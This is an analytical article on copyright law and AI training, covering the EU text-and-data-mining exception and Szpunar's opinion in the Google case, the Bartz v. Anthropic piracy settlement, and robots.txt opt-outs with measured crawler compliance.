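The EU half of this example assumes that the directive's definition of mining covers training, which the Court of Justice has not confirmed. Read literally, the definition fits, because the weights record patterns and correlations in the text. But it also requires that the analysis be done "in order to generate information", and training may not have that purpose. A researcher who mines ten thousand articles wants to learn something, such as how often they report floods, whereas a developer wants a model that can write and does not examine the weights to find such facts.

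According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, the Hungarian publisher Like Company argued in its case against Google that training falls outside the exception because it causes economic harm and does not serve legitimate scientific research. The research point is weak, since only Article 3 requires a research purpose. Google argued that Gemini does not store articles but breaks its training data into tokens and generates new text from probabilities. That argument is about whether there is a copy at all, not what the exception means.

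In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar argues that the training questions are inadmissible, partly for lack of evidence about what Google trained on. He also says training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers. Rijo reports that Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles. On Szpunar's view, then, even proof that Gemini was trained on all of them would not have helped the publisher.

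He still answers the questions, though his answers are partly provisional. After considering training outside the EU, he finds that developers reproduce works both when they prepare data and when they train models. These reproductions need an exception, and he reads the text, context and purpose of Article 4 as covering them. He examines separately whether the finished model is itself a copy.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives considerable support to the reading that Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive covers AI training. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover training. One could still argue that a later regulation about AI safety and transparency cannot expand an existing copyright exception, but a court that accepted this argument would have to explain the purpose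 of the requirement.

Szpunar finds that this reading passes the three-step test, though he accepts some of the facts that rights holders rely on. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, cites passages where Szpunar says that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But Szpunar also notes that individual licences would carry considerable transaction costs and that copyright does not protect against competition as such.

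The opt-out makes these statements easier to reconcile, because those who lose revenue under the exception are then mainly those who do not object. The opt-out is less useful to an author whose works other people have posted online.

*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, which appeared before the opinion, reaches the opposite conclusion. Lucchi and Dornis argue that outputs can serve as functional substitutes for the works a model learned from, and so interfere with their normal exploitation. They accept that substitution alone does not make an output infringing, but think courts should consider it when deciding how far an exception may go. They and Szpunar therefore disagree about what the three-step test protects. If it protects only income from uses that copyright controls, a chatbot that draws readers away with new text does no relevant harm. If it protects the author's market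 more generally, an exception for training could fail the test even if no output copied a sentence.

Schrepel, a competition scholar, criticizes the factual basis of the opinion. He and a second reader found that 34 of its 239 points make claims about the market, and that 18 of those cite no source. None of the 34 cites a competition authority, although five authorities have examined the dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel grants that a claim isn't wrong merely because it lacks a source, and that several of the unsourced ones are standard. He mainly disputes Szpunar's belief that publishers have a strong bargaining position. Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results.

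This criticism applies more strongly to the part of the opinion about chatbot answers than to the part about training. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar names Google-Extended, a separate signal that Google provides, as one valid way to opt out of training. A publisher can send that signal without leaving the search engine. But the lack of measurements matters for training too, because whether prejudice is "unreasonable" depends partly on the amount, and the opinion gives no figures for how much licensing income the exception costs.

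Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, had warned the Court against deciding such questions in this case because the facts in the reference were unclear and its implications could be far-reaching. They nevertheless thought the publisher had a plausible complaint about the chatbot's answers.

The Court had not ruled by mid-November 2026, and Cornelißen found no judgment date. The Court often follows its Advocate General. If it does so here, it will decline to answer the training questions, and an opinion will support Article 4 but there will be no binding interpretation. A ruling that did answer them would bind the Hungarian court and, according to the Court's press release, other national courts facing a similar problem.

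### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no exception written for text and data mining or for AI training, so the company with three news sites would have to rely on fair use for all of them.

The largest developers have mostly asked the government to defend this arrangement. In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. In its March submission, OpenAI asked the government to preserve American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, which the company presented as a "freedom to learn" and a matter of national security. It argued that the United States would lose to China if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones lost fair use. It also criticised the European opt-out and wanted the government to discourage other countries from imposing restrictive copyright rules on American companies.

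Google made a similar but milder request in its submission the same month. It endorsed both fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions as ways to train on publicly available material, and complained that negotiations with data holders can be long and unpredictable. Neither company drafted a new exception. One likely reason is that a bill in Congress would attract conditions, such as an opt-out or a duty to disclose sources, while a win in court might come with none, though the companies could also lose there.

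The Action Plan of July 2025 made no recommendation on copyright, although President Trump said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book. In the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House said it believes that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, acknowledged that others disagree, and recommended that Congress leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. This would make licences cheaper to arrange, but it would not decide whether developers need them.

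Some senators want Congress to settle the question in favour of rights holders. In July 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express prior consent. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn released a draft of a much wider AI bill, under which unauthorised use of copyrighted works for training would not be fair use. Such a rule would bring the United States close to full licensing, and the company would then need permission even from the *Courier*.

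## Lawful access and pirated copies

The EU and Singapore make their training exceptions depend on lawful access. The text of the US fair use law has no such condition, but in June 2025 a federal court in California made a similar distinction between books that the AI company Anthropic had bought and books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

### What lawful access means

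The preamble to the EU's 2019 directive describes lawful access broadly, to include anything freely available online and works reached through a subscription, an open-access policy or other lawful means.

Of the two EU exceptions, Article 3 covers works to which a research organisation has lawful access, while Article 4, which companies rely on, covers "lawfully accessible works" in the text that Szpunar quotes. A developer could use this difference to argue that a novel on sale to anyone is "lawfully accessible" even if the developer took its copy from a shadow library. The preamble counts against this reading, because it refers to works that the user has accessed lawfully.

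Cornelißen reports that Szpunar's November 2026 opinion closes this loophole for manifestly illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, and also rules out bypassing technical protections. A crawler that collects billions of pages cannot check who owns each one, and the word "manifestly" suggests that such checks aren't required. The judges may still adopt a stricter or looser test.

Singapore's Act is more explicit. A developer lacks lawful access if it bypassed a paywall or breached a database's terms of use, unless the Act makes those terms void. Under a separate condition, if the source copy infringes copyright, the exception still applies as long as the developer did not know this. If the copy came from a flagrantly infringing website, the developer must also show that it could not reasonably have known the site was of that kind. The government can also prescribe purposes for which people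 may knowingly use infringing copies.

### Hard cases

An open web page is the easiest case, because a developer has lawful access to the free *Courier* in both the EU and Singapore. Google argued that publishers of free articles also implicitly license chatbots to reuse them, but Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected that argument.

A paying subscriber has lawful access to a paywalled article, but someone who bypasses the paywall does not. Many paywalls do not keep out all non-subscribers, however. Some newspapers send the full text to every browser and hide it with a script, so a crawler that ignores scripts receives the whole article. The Court of Justice of the European Union, summarising Szpunar's views on chatbots that retrieve articles, refers to circumventing "effective" technical measures. A court would have to decide whether a paywall is effective if any simple crawler can get the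 full text.

Terms that forbid scraping, such as a notice at the bottom of each page of a free site, are harder to classify. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar considers such terms under the opt-out, and that they may count as one if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This matters to universities because rightsholders cannot opt out of the research exception, but a publisher could still shut out researchers if such terms made access unlawful. In Singapore, a term that bans data analysis is void, but a subscriber who shares a password against the database's rules may lose lawful access.

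Someone who buys a printed book has lawful access to it, and the EU exception permits scanning it for training unless the publisher has opted out. The usual EU and Singaporean limits on keeping and using copies apply to the scan.

A crawler can't distinguish a pirated copy on an open site from any other page. If a fan has pasted the lighthouse novel into a gardening forum, a developer that scrapes the forum probably satisfies Singapore's test, because it doesn't know about the infringement. It may also satisfy Szpunar's, because a gardening forum is not a manifestly illegal source. A developer that downloads the same novel from a shadow library fails both tests.

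A developer that downloads a dataset assembled by someone else may not be able to tell where the works came from. Even if the compiler took every article from an open page, the EU exceptions let it only copy the articles, not distribute them. The developer could argue that it has lawful access because the pages are open to everyone. A publisher could reply that the developer's copy came from an infringing distribution. In Singapore, the developer may be protected if it did not know about the infringement, but probably not for copies it makes after a publisher has told it.

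### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In August 2024, authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021, Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. That June, he downloaded at least five million copies from the shadow library LibGen, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

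For legal reasons, Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, for many millions of dollars. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the scans and the pirated files in a central library that it planned to keep forever, and its engineers selected books from the library for training.

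Anthropic argued that all this copying served a single use, training. Alsup treated training and the library as separate uses, and he distinguished the library's bought books from its pirated ones.

Alsup found that training was fair use. He assumed in the authors' favour that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. But the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing passage, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup wrote that this would be a different case if users had received such passages.

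Scanning the bought books was also fair use, for a narrower reason. Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and then destroyed, and Anthropic did not share the scans outside the company. A developer that resold the paper copies after scanning them would have a weaker argument, because there would be two copies where the publisher had sold one.

Alsup held that the pirated library was not fair use and counted all four factors against it. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, so he treated building the library as a separate use, which took the place of buying the books. Anthropic pointed out that it could have borrowed books or bought them used without paying the authors, but Alsup replied that it had done neither. Anthropic also argued that the loss from one unsold book was too small to count, but under the fourth factor courts consider what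 would happen if everyone were allowed to do the same. Buying a copy later would not cancel the liability, though it might reduce the damages.

Alsup did not need to rule on a developer that downloads a pirated book, trains on it at once and deletes it, but he doubted that anyone could justify this if the book was on sale. Two days after that ruling, in the case against Meta, Chhabria judged the downloads in light of the training they were for. Alsup also distinguished his case from those involving works that nobody could buy or borrow, and from those involving pirated images that a search engine had copied incidentally while indexing the whole web. On the second point he is close to Szpunar and Singapore, since all three are harder on a developer that seeks out pirated works than on one that comes across them.

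Under Alsup's reasoning, a pirated source does not necessarily make later training copies unlawful. Anthropic had drawn some of its training sets from the pirated collections, yet he found the training copies fair without sorting them by source. Article 4 would probably give a different result because it covers only copies of lawfully accessible works. A developer that began with a shadow library would have no exception for the original downloads or the later training copies.

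The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, criticizes Alsup's analysis of training in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*. It argues that he misread Supreme Court precedent and overlooked the harm to the market, but it welcomes his ruling on the pirated library.

### The settlement

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library, and the two sides agreed to settle in August 2025. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the agreement on 20 July 2026. According to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. That is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work. At trial, the authors could have won between about $362 million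 at that minimum and $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or received nothing if they lost.

Rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the works by April 2026. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, and the novelist Courtney Milan calculated that this left $3,127 for each claimed work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and the publisher normally split the payment equally, so many authors will receive a little over $1,500. One class member and three law firms, two of them acting together, filed notices of appeal in August 2026. The class member's appeal in particular could delay the payments.

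More than seven million downloaded copies, some of them duplicates, thus led to payment for fewer than half a million works. The settlement also leaves out books that appeared only in Books3, books without a standard identifying number, and books whose owners had not registered them in time with the US Copyright Office. The owners of these books keep their claims but would have to sue for themselves. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have already sued.

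Before Anthropic settled, Alsup had found the training fair, and the claim going to trial concerned the pirated copies in the company's library. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the money as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude. Anthropic also stated in the settlement that no part of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The authors gave up claims about past copying and training, but not about outputs or about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

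### Remedies for a pirated source

A court or legislature could make the developer pay damages, delete the files, or delete the model and train a new one without them.

Damages deter piracy well if they exceed what the books would have cost. $1.5 billion spread over seven million downloads is roughly $214 a copy, far more than most second-hand books cost. The deterrent is weaker for a start-up that expects either to become rich or to go bankrupt, because it would pay years later from its profits or not at all. The deterrent also depends on American rules. In a country where an author has to prove an actual loss, the loss from one pirated ebook may be little more than its price, so a developer there would risk almost nothing by trying piracy first.

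Per-work damages also give developers a reason to keep poor records. Anthropic downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs along with the books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and such data makes it much easier to work out whom to pay. Courts can counter this incentive by holding gaps in the record against the developer, as Alsup did when Anthropic resisted showing which copies it had used for training.

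The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Deletion prevents further use and leaks, but it is a weak deterrent because a developer that has finished training has already had most of the benefit. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of books by the time of the settlement.

Forced retraining would take away that benefit, but its cost has little to do with the harm. Suppose a developer spent $100 million training a model on ten million works, one of which was a pirated copy of the lighthouse novel. If the novelist could have the model destroyed, the developer might pay her millions to keep it, all over a fifteen-dollar ebook. That threat would make developers check their sources carefully, but also avoid any old or obscure work with an uncertain history. Courts may also be too slow for the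 remedy to work. Five years passed between the Books3 download and the approval of the settlement, and developers replace their models much faster than that.

One class member objected, asking that Anthropic's models be deleted. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection because it went beyond the settlement, so she did not decide whether a court could ever order deletion. Alsup's ruling would make such an order hard to justify, since he found the training itself lawful. In the EU, a court's power to order deletion may depend on whether the finished model counts as a copy of the works.

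Damages well above the lawful price, together with deletion of the pirated copies, would be enough in most cases. Requiring a developer to retrain makes more sense if it knowingly built a model largely from shadow libraries and the owners cannot claim enough money to outweigh what it gained.

### Whether the condition protects publishers

The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news publishers, joined dozens of other organisations in writing to Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, on 19 October 2026 to oppose reported plans for a safe harbour for AI developers. They argued that experience in the EU shows that lawful-access requirements "fail to operate as the kind of safeguard they sound like".

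Anthropic's book-buying, which the letter does not mention, is a good example. A company that can buy and scan used books has little reason to negotiate with publishers, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that a market in training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. Under that ruling, a developer has to pay at most the price of one copy to train on a printed book, no matter how many models it trains or how many people use them.

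Free news sites get even less. The Hungarian publisher Like Company, which is suing Google, runs a site about Lake Balaton that is funded by advertising, according to Rijo. Any crawler can lawfully access every article there without buying anything from the advertisers.

Defenders of the condition can answer that publishers decide how open to be. A newspaper can put up a paywall, charge companies more than households, and block crawlers, and on Szpunar's reading a developer may not bypass these restrictions. Ignoring the condition can also be expensive, as Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case in which the training itself was lawful.

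This is a good answer for a publisher that sells a specialist archive nobody else has, but a much weaker one for a site that depends on being open, because a paywall would drive away the readers its advertisers pay for. Schrepel points out that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain effectively with Google. The European Copyright Society, in the comment by Mezei and colleagues, worries about the opposite danger, that a rash ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals without settling creators' consent or their share of the revenue. Neither concern addresses the problem facing the publisher of the site about Lake Balaton, who needs a way to refuse training while keeping the pages open to readers.

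## Opting out of training

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine a work only if its rights holder has not objected, so a publisher can leave every page open to readers and still declare that nobody may train on them. How well this works depends on what courts accept as an objection and whether a developer's software finds it.

### What counts as an objection

Under Article 4(3), the exception does not cover works whose use is "expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner". For content published online, the article gives machine-readable means as an example, but the preamble treats them as the only appropriate means. The preamble counts a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable, even though they are written for people to read.

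Member states have worded the rule differently. Lawenda (2026) compares five national versions in *Who sets the consent signal?*. In Germany, an objection to the mining of online works is effective only in machine-readable form. Poland also requires metadata. Czech and Hungarian law specify machine-readable means. Slovak law specifies no form, though courts there must still interpret it in line with the directive.

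### *Kneschke v. LAION*

The fullest ruling so far on what "machine-readable" means comes from a German case over a photograph by Robert Kneschke that LAION copied for its dataset. The dataset contains over 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. LAION downloaded the picture in 2021 from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms banned automated downloading, and used a trained model to check that its caption was accurate. Kneschke relied on the agency's terms as an opt-out.

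Hamburg's Regional Court did not need to decide that point in September 2024, because it applied the research exception, which has no opt-out. The judges still suggested that the agency's terms might be machine-readable, since language models can now interpret such text. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) points out that the court did not consider what software could do in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

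Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The Higher Regional Court held that both EU exceptions covered the copying, and it set a test for opt-outs. Software must be able to capture the text of an objection and interpret it, so that an automated process leaves the work out. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls this "machine-actionable". Freshfields, a law firm, notes that an objection does not have to mention text and data mining by name if its wording covers mining. This didn't help Kneschke, because the court applied its test to the technology of 2021 and he had not shown that software of that time could interpret the agency's terms.

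Under this test, a sentence that failed as an opt-out in 2021 may succeed in 2026. Open Future doubts that the court would rule the same way on a download made in 2025. Szpunar leans toward the same view in his opinion on the Google case, where he would accept terms that current crawlers can reliably interpret.

Courts elsewhere in the EU disagree. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban written in a policy on a public web page. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam required that software be able to detect and process the objection, and it found a robots.txt file that excluded only certain AI crawlers insufficient. Neither case concerned AI training. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled its hearing of Kneschke's case for 3 September 2026 and had not ruled by October. The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon either, since Szpunar advised it not to answer the training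 questions. However, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) reports that two more generative AI cases from Hungary are pending there.

Lawenda sampled websites in five countries and found that between 0.005% and 0.092% of them objected to mining or AI training in their terms. But a single stock agency can hold a very large number of pictures under one set of terms, so the number of works affected may be much larger than the number of sites.

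The Hamburg appeal court also treated the agency's objection as Kneschke's own, which helps authors whose publisher or agency objects. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the ruling leaves open what happens when the agency's policy contradicts the author's wishes.

### What developers have promised

Courts are still working out what developers must look for. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots run on. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt files. They also promise to identify and comply with protocols from standards organisations, and with other widely adopted protocols that stakeholders have "generally agreed" on in EU-level discussions.

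The code does not change the law. Lawenda notes that signing it does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, and that objections made by other appropriate means remain effective. Developers that have not signed must still respect opt-outs under the AI Act. But the code gives publishers a good reason to start with robots.txt, because it is the only signal that every company signing the copyright chapter has promised to follow.

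### How a crawler reads robots.txt

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the root of a website, in which the owner lists the pages that each crawler may fetch. The convention dates from 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a formal version in 2022. Suppose the *Herald*, the free news site from the earlier example, publishes this file:

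```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. Before it fetches the *Herald*'s article at /news/flood, it should download this file and look for a group of lines under its own name. Because the file has one, GPTBot ignores the group marked with an asterisk, which is only for crawlers that the file does not name. It then compares the article's address with the two rules in its group. "Disallow: /" matches because every address begins with a slash, and "Allow: /about/" does not match, so GPTBot should not fetch the article. It may fetch /about/staff, because both rules match that address and the longer one takes precedence.

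OpenAI's search crawler has a different name, OAI-SearchBot. The file has no entry for it, so the asterisk rule applies and the crawler may fetch everything except the drafts. The *Herald* can therefore appear in ChatGPT's search results without supplying training data. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) lists similar pairs of names for other developers, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot.

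Google-Extended works differently because it has no crawler of its own. Googlebot still fetches the pages for search, but Google promises not to use them for some of its generative models.

The *Herald* forgot to list CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that is the main source of web data for training AI models. CCBot therefore also falls under the asterisk and may copy the flood article. The *Herald* does object to training in its Content-Signal line, a format that the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, but that line only expresses a preference about how a page is used after a crawler has fetched it. A developer that later downloads the article from Common Crawl would have to find out what the *Herald*'s file contained on the day of the crawl.

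An owner who blocks crawlers by name has to know every crawler and keep the list up to date. The owner can instead use the asterisk to block all crawlers and admit only a few trusted search engines, but the site then risks not appearing in any new one. If the robots.txt file is missing, a crawler may treat the whole site as open, but if the server breaks down, it should treat the whole site as closed.

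### Signals tied to a place and signals tied to a work

Robots.txt applies to particular web addresses, but a copyrighted work may appear at thousands of them. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) was designed with Article 4 in mind but has the same limitation. To use it, the owner puts a small file in a standard folder on the site, or adds a line to each page or to the server's responses. This reserves the right to mine and states the terms on which others may do so.

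The IETF has a working group on AI preferences that is trying to agree on common terms for such signals and on a way to put them in robots.txt. Paul Keller, who wrote Open Future's analysis and is an editor of the group's draft, reported in December 2025 that the work had largely stalled since the summer. The draft then defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and the group was not close to consensus on either. Common terms matter because a crawler can't act reliably on an objection to "AI use" if the publisher means chatbot answers and the developer takes it to mean training.

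Other signals are attached to the work itself. A photographer can write an objection into an image file's metadata, next to the caption and credit, and every copy that preserves the metadata will include the objection. A registry would instead keep a central list of works that developers may not use, and developers would check the list before training.

| Signal | Who can set it | Copies it misses |
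|---|---|---|
| Names in robots.txt | Whoever runs the site | Reposts on other sites, and pages taken by crawlers the file does not name |
| TDMRep or Content Signals | Whoever runs the site | Reposts on other sites, and copies passed on without the signal |
| Metadata inside a file | Whoever makes or edits the file | Copies that have lost their metadata, and text pasted into a page |
| Registry | Anyone able to show ownership | Works nobody registered, and altered copies that software fails to match |

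If a fan pastes the lighthouse novel into a gardening forum, the novelist's robots.txt file does not cover that copy, and the copy has no metadata. Only a registry with good matching software would catch it. Lucchi (2025) concludes in *Generative AI and Copyright*, a study for the European Parliament, that no current tagging protocol can reliably track duplicates.

Many authors have no site of their own. A freelance journalist's articles are on newspapers' sites and a photographer's pictures are on clients' sites, and the people who run those sites decide what their robots.txt files contain. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) makes the same point about rights holders.

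New signals also do little to remove works from old datasets. An owner who blocks CCBot today keeps new pages out of Common Crawl, but copies from earlier years remain in circulation. LAION's dataset gives owners slightly more room to change their minds, because it contains links rather than pictures, and a developer has to visit each site again to download the pictures. An owner could also argue that each new training run makes new copies, and that an objection made before the run applies to those copies. The developer would reply that it collected the work lawfully before anyone objected.

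Opting out is harder when the same crawler serves both search and AI. According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), site owners who want to keep their text out of chatbot answers often still want search engines to index them, so they hesitate to block any crawler. Google-Extended lets owners opt out of training while staying in search, but it does not cover the AI answers that Google builds on its search crawl. An owner who is unsure which crawler does what may leave everything open to be safe.

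### How many sites opt out

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the web domains behind three widely used training datasets and found an early rush to opt out. According to the summary of the results in *terms.txt* (2026), hardly any text in these datasets came from sites that restricted AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, the restrictions covered more than 5% of all the text and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains.

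Lawenda's study is much larger and more recent. In October 2026 a crawler visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, and reached 3,445,751 sites. A site counted as opting out if it blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, used a machine-readable signal against mining or training, or objected in plain words in a file meant for crawlers. The share of sites opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because a site that blocks Common Crawl rarely appears on a list made from it. A random sample from the Slovak domain registry avoids this problem, and 4.30% of its sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list.

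Popular sites opt out far more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most visited, 31.3% opted out. The rate is higher still among reputable news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared them with sites that spread misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A developer that respects every opt-out and does not license the blocked material could therefore end up training on less reliable news.

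Companies that depend on being found online, by contrast, seldom block AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues, who run a business measuring how visible companies are in AI answers, read the robots.txt files of 569 startups on 7 October 2026. Only 18 blocked any training crawler, and 3 blocked a search crawler. Fifteen blocked at least one training crawler but admitted all the AI search crawlers checked, a choice that giving the crawlers separate names is meant to allow.

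In each of the five countries Lawenda studied, more than 93% of opt-outs rely mainly on robots.txt, including Content Signals lines. TDMRep accounts for at most 1.73%. Between 20% and 42% of the sites that opt out by naming crawlers name only one company's crawlers, an opt-out that the Amsterdam court might consider insufficient.

Lawenda also worked out who had written each signal by matching the files against the templates of known platforms. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from platform defaults, almost all of them from Shoptet, an online shop host whose standard settings allow search and disallow training. Without that template, the Czech rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. Across the platforms in the study, opt-outs that were on by default appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that customers had to switch on themselves appeared on at most 2.1%.

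Most Czech opt-outs thus protect shop pages whose owners may never have thought about AI. Article 4(3) requires rights holders to reserve their rights expressly, and Lawenda considers it an open question whether a platform's default meets that condition. If it doesn't, developers could argue that they may ignore about three quarters of the Czech signals, though the file alone doesn't show which ones the owners chose.

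### Whether crawlers comply

A crawler that ignores a site's robots.txt file still gets the page, unless the site also has a technical block. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how often this happens. In early 2025 they ran four versions of the file on one busy university website, for two weeks each. The mildest was the university's usual file, which barred crawlers from only three addresses. The next set a 30-second wait between pages. The third barred crawlers from everything except one folder, and the last barred them from the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, most of them from search engines. Under the full ban, crawlers were still allowed to download robots.txt itself, so the researchers measured each crawler's compliance as the share of its requests that went to that file.

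Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Averaged across types of crawler, it was 62% for the waiting-time rule, 31% for the single-folder rule and 26% for the full ban. Those averages include many crawlers unrelated to AI. Compliance with the full ban was much higher among crawlers that collect AI training data, at 77%, though it varied widely between them.

| Crawler | Operator | Promised to follow robots.txt? | Compliance, one folder open | Compliance, full ban |
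|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 2.8% |

In early 2025, an owner who wanted to keep OpenAI or Anthropic out altogether had good reason to trust robots.txt, but could not count on it against ByteDance. A smaller test cited by Kim and colleagues had similar results. Six of the seven AI crawlers that visited obeyed the file, as their operators had promised. The seventh, ByteDance's Bytespider, did not obey, and ByteDance had made no such promise. Some of the noncompliance occurred because crawlers never checked robots.txt, which was true of 15 of the 47 crawlers studied under the full ban.

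These figures come from one site and rely on the names crawlers give themselves. Kim and colleagues found signs that some visitors use a reputable crawler's name, so a few of the offences may be attributed to the wrong crawler. A crawler disguised as an ordinary browser would not be counted under its developer's name. The test also did not cover Googlebot, the largest case, because it was among the exempt crawlers.

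Server records cannot show whether Google honours an opt-out made through Google-Extended, because Googlebot fetches the same pages either way. The site's owner has to take Google's word for how it uses them. Content Signals have the same weakness, because no test of crawlers can show whether a developer left a page out of training after collecting it for some other purpose.

### The Commission's list of protocols

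The code of practice refers to protocols that stakeholders have "generally agreed" on. The Commission consulted on which protocols meet that description from December 2025 to 23 January 2026. It planned to hold workshops and then publish a list. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reported that the Commission would review the list at least every two years. Participants disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second. By October it had not published the list.

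The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, argues in *Copyright & AI* (2026) that none of the seven candidates is fit for purpose. It is most critical of the two it believes the Commission favours, TDMRep and a metadata system from the Creator Assertions Working Group. French publishers developed TDMRep through a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which has never adopted it as a standard. People can alter metadata, software routinely strips it out, and it cannot reliably show who owns a work. The CCIA wants the Commission to leave the matter to bodies such as the IETF. It also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops.

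The evidence supports part of this argument. TDMRep is rare, and the code asks for widely adopted protocols. Lawenda found TDMRep opt-outs on between 1 and 173 domains per country. The complaint about being shut out is weaker, because the Commission by default invited companies that had signed the code. If the IETF's work is still stalled, the proposed remedy of waiting for it means relying on robots.txt, which does nothing for authors who have no website.

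Rights holders have been building tools and pressing for a say in the choice. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, urged members with technical expertise to take part in the consultation. A group backed mainly by American online publishers and content delivery networks released Really Simple Licensing in December 2025. It uses robots.txt to direct crawlers to a file of licence terms, so a publisher could name a price as well as turn crawlers away. Keller worries that such signals could lead to a web where intermediaries charge for each visit.

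In September 2026 the Commission opened a wider consultation on copyright, with responses due by 3 November. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) lists the use of protected content in AI among the consultation's four topics. The consultation concerns possible future measures, whereas the protocol list would only help developers apply Article 4.

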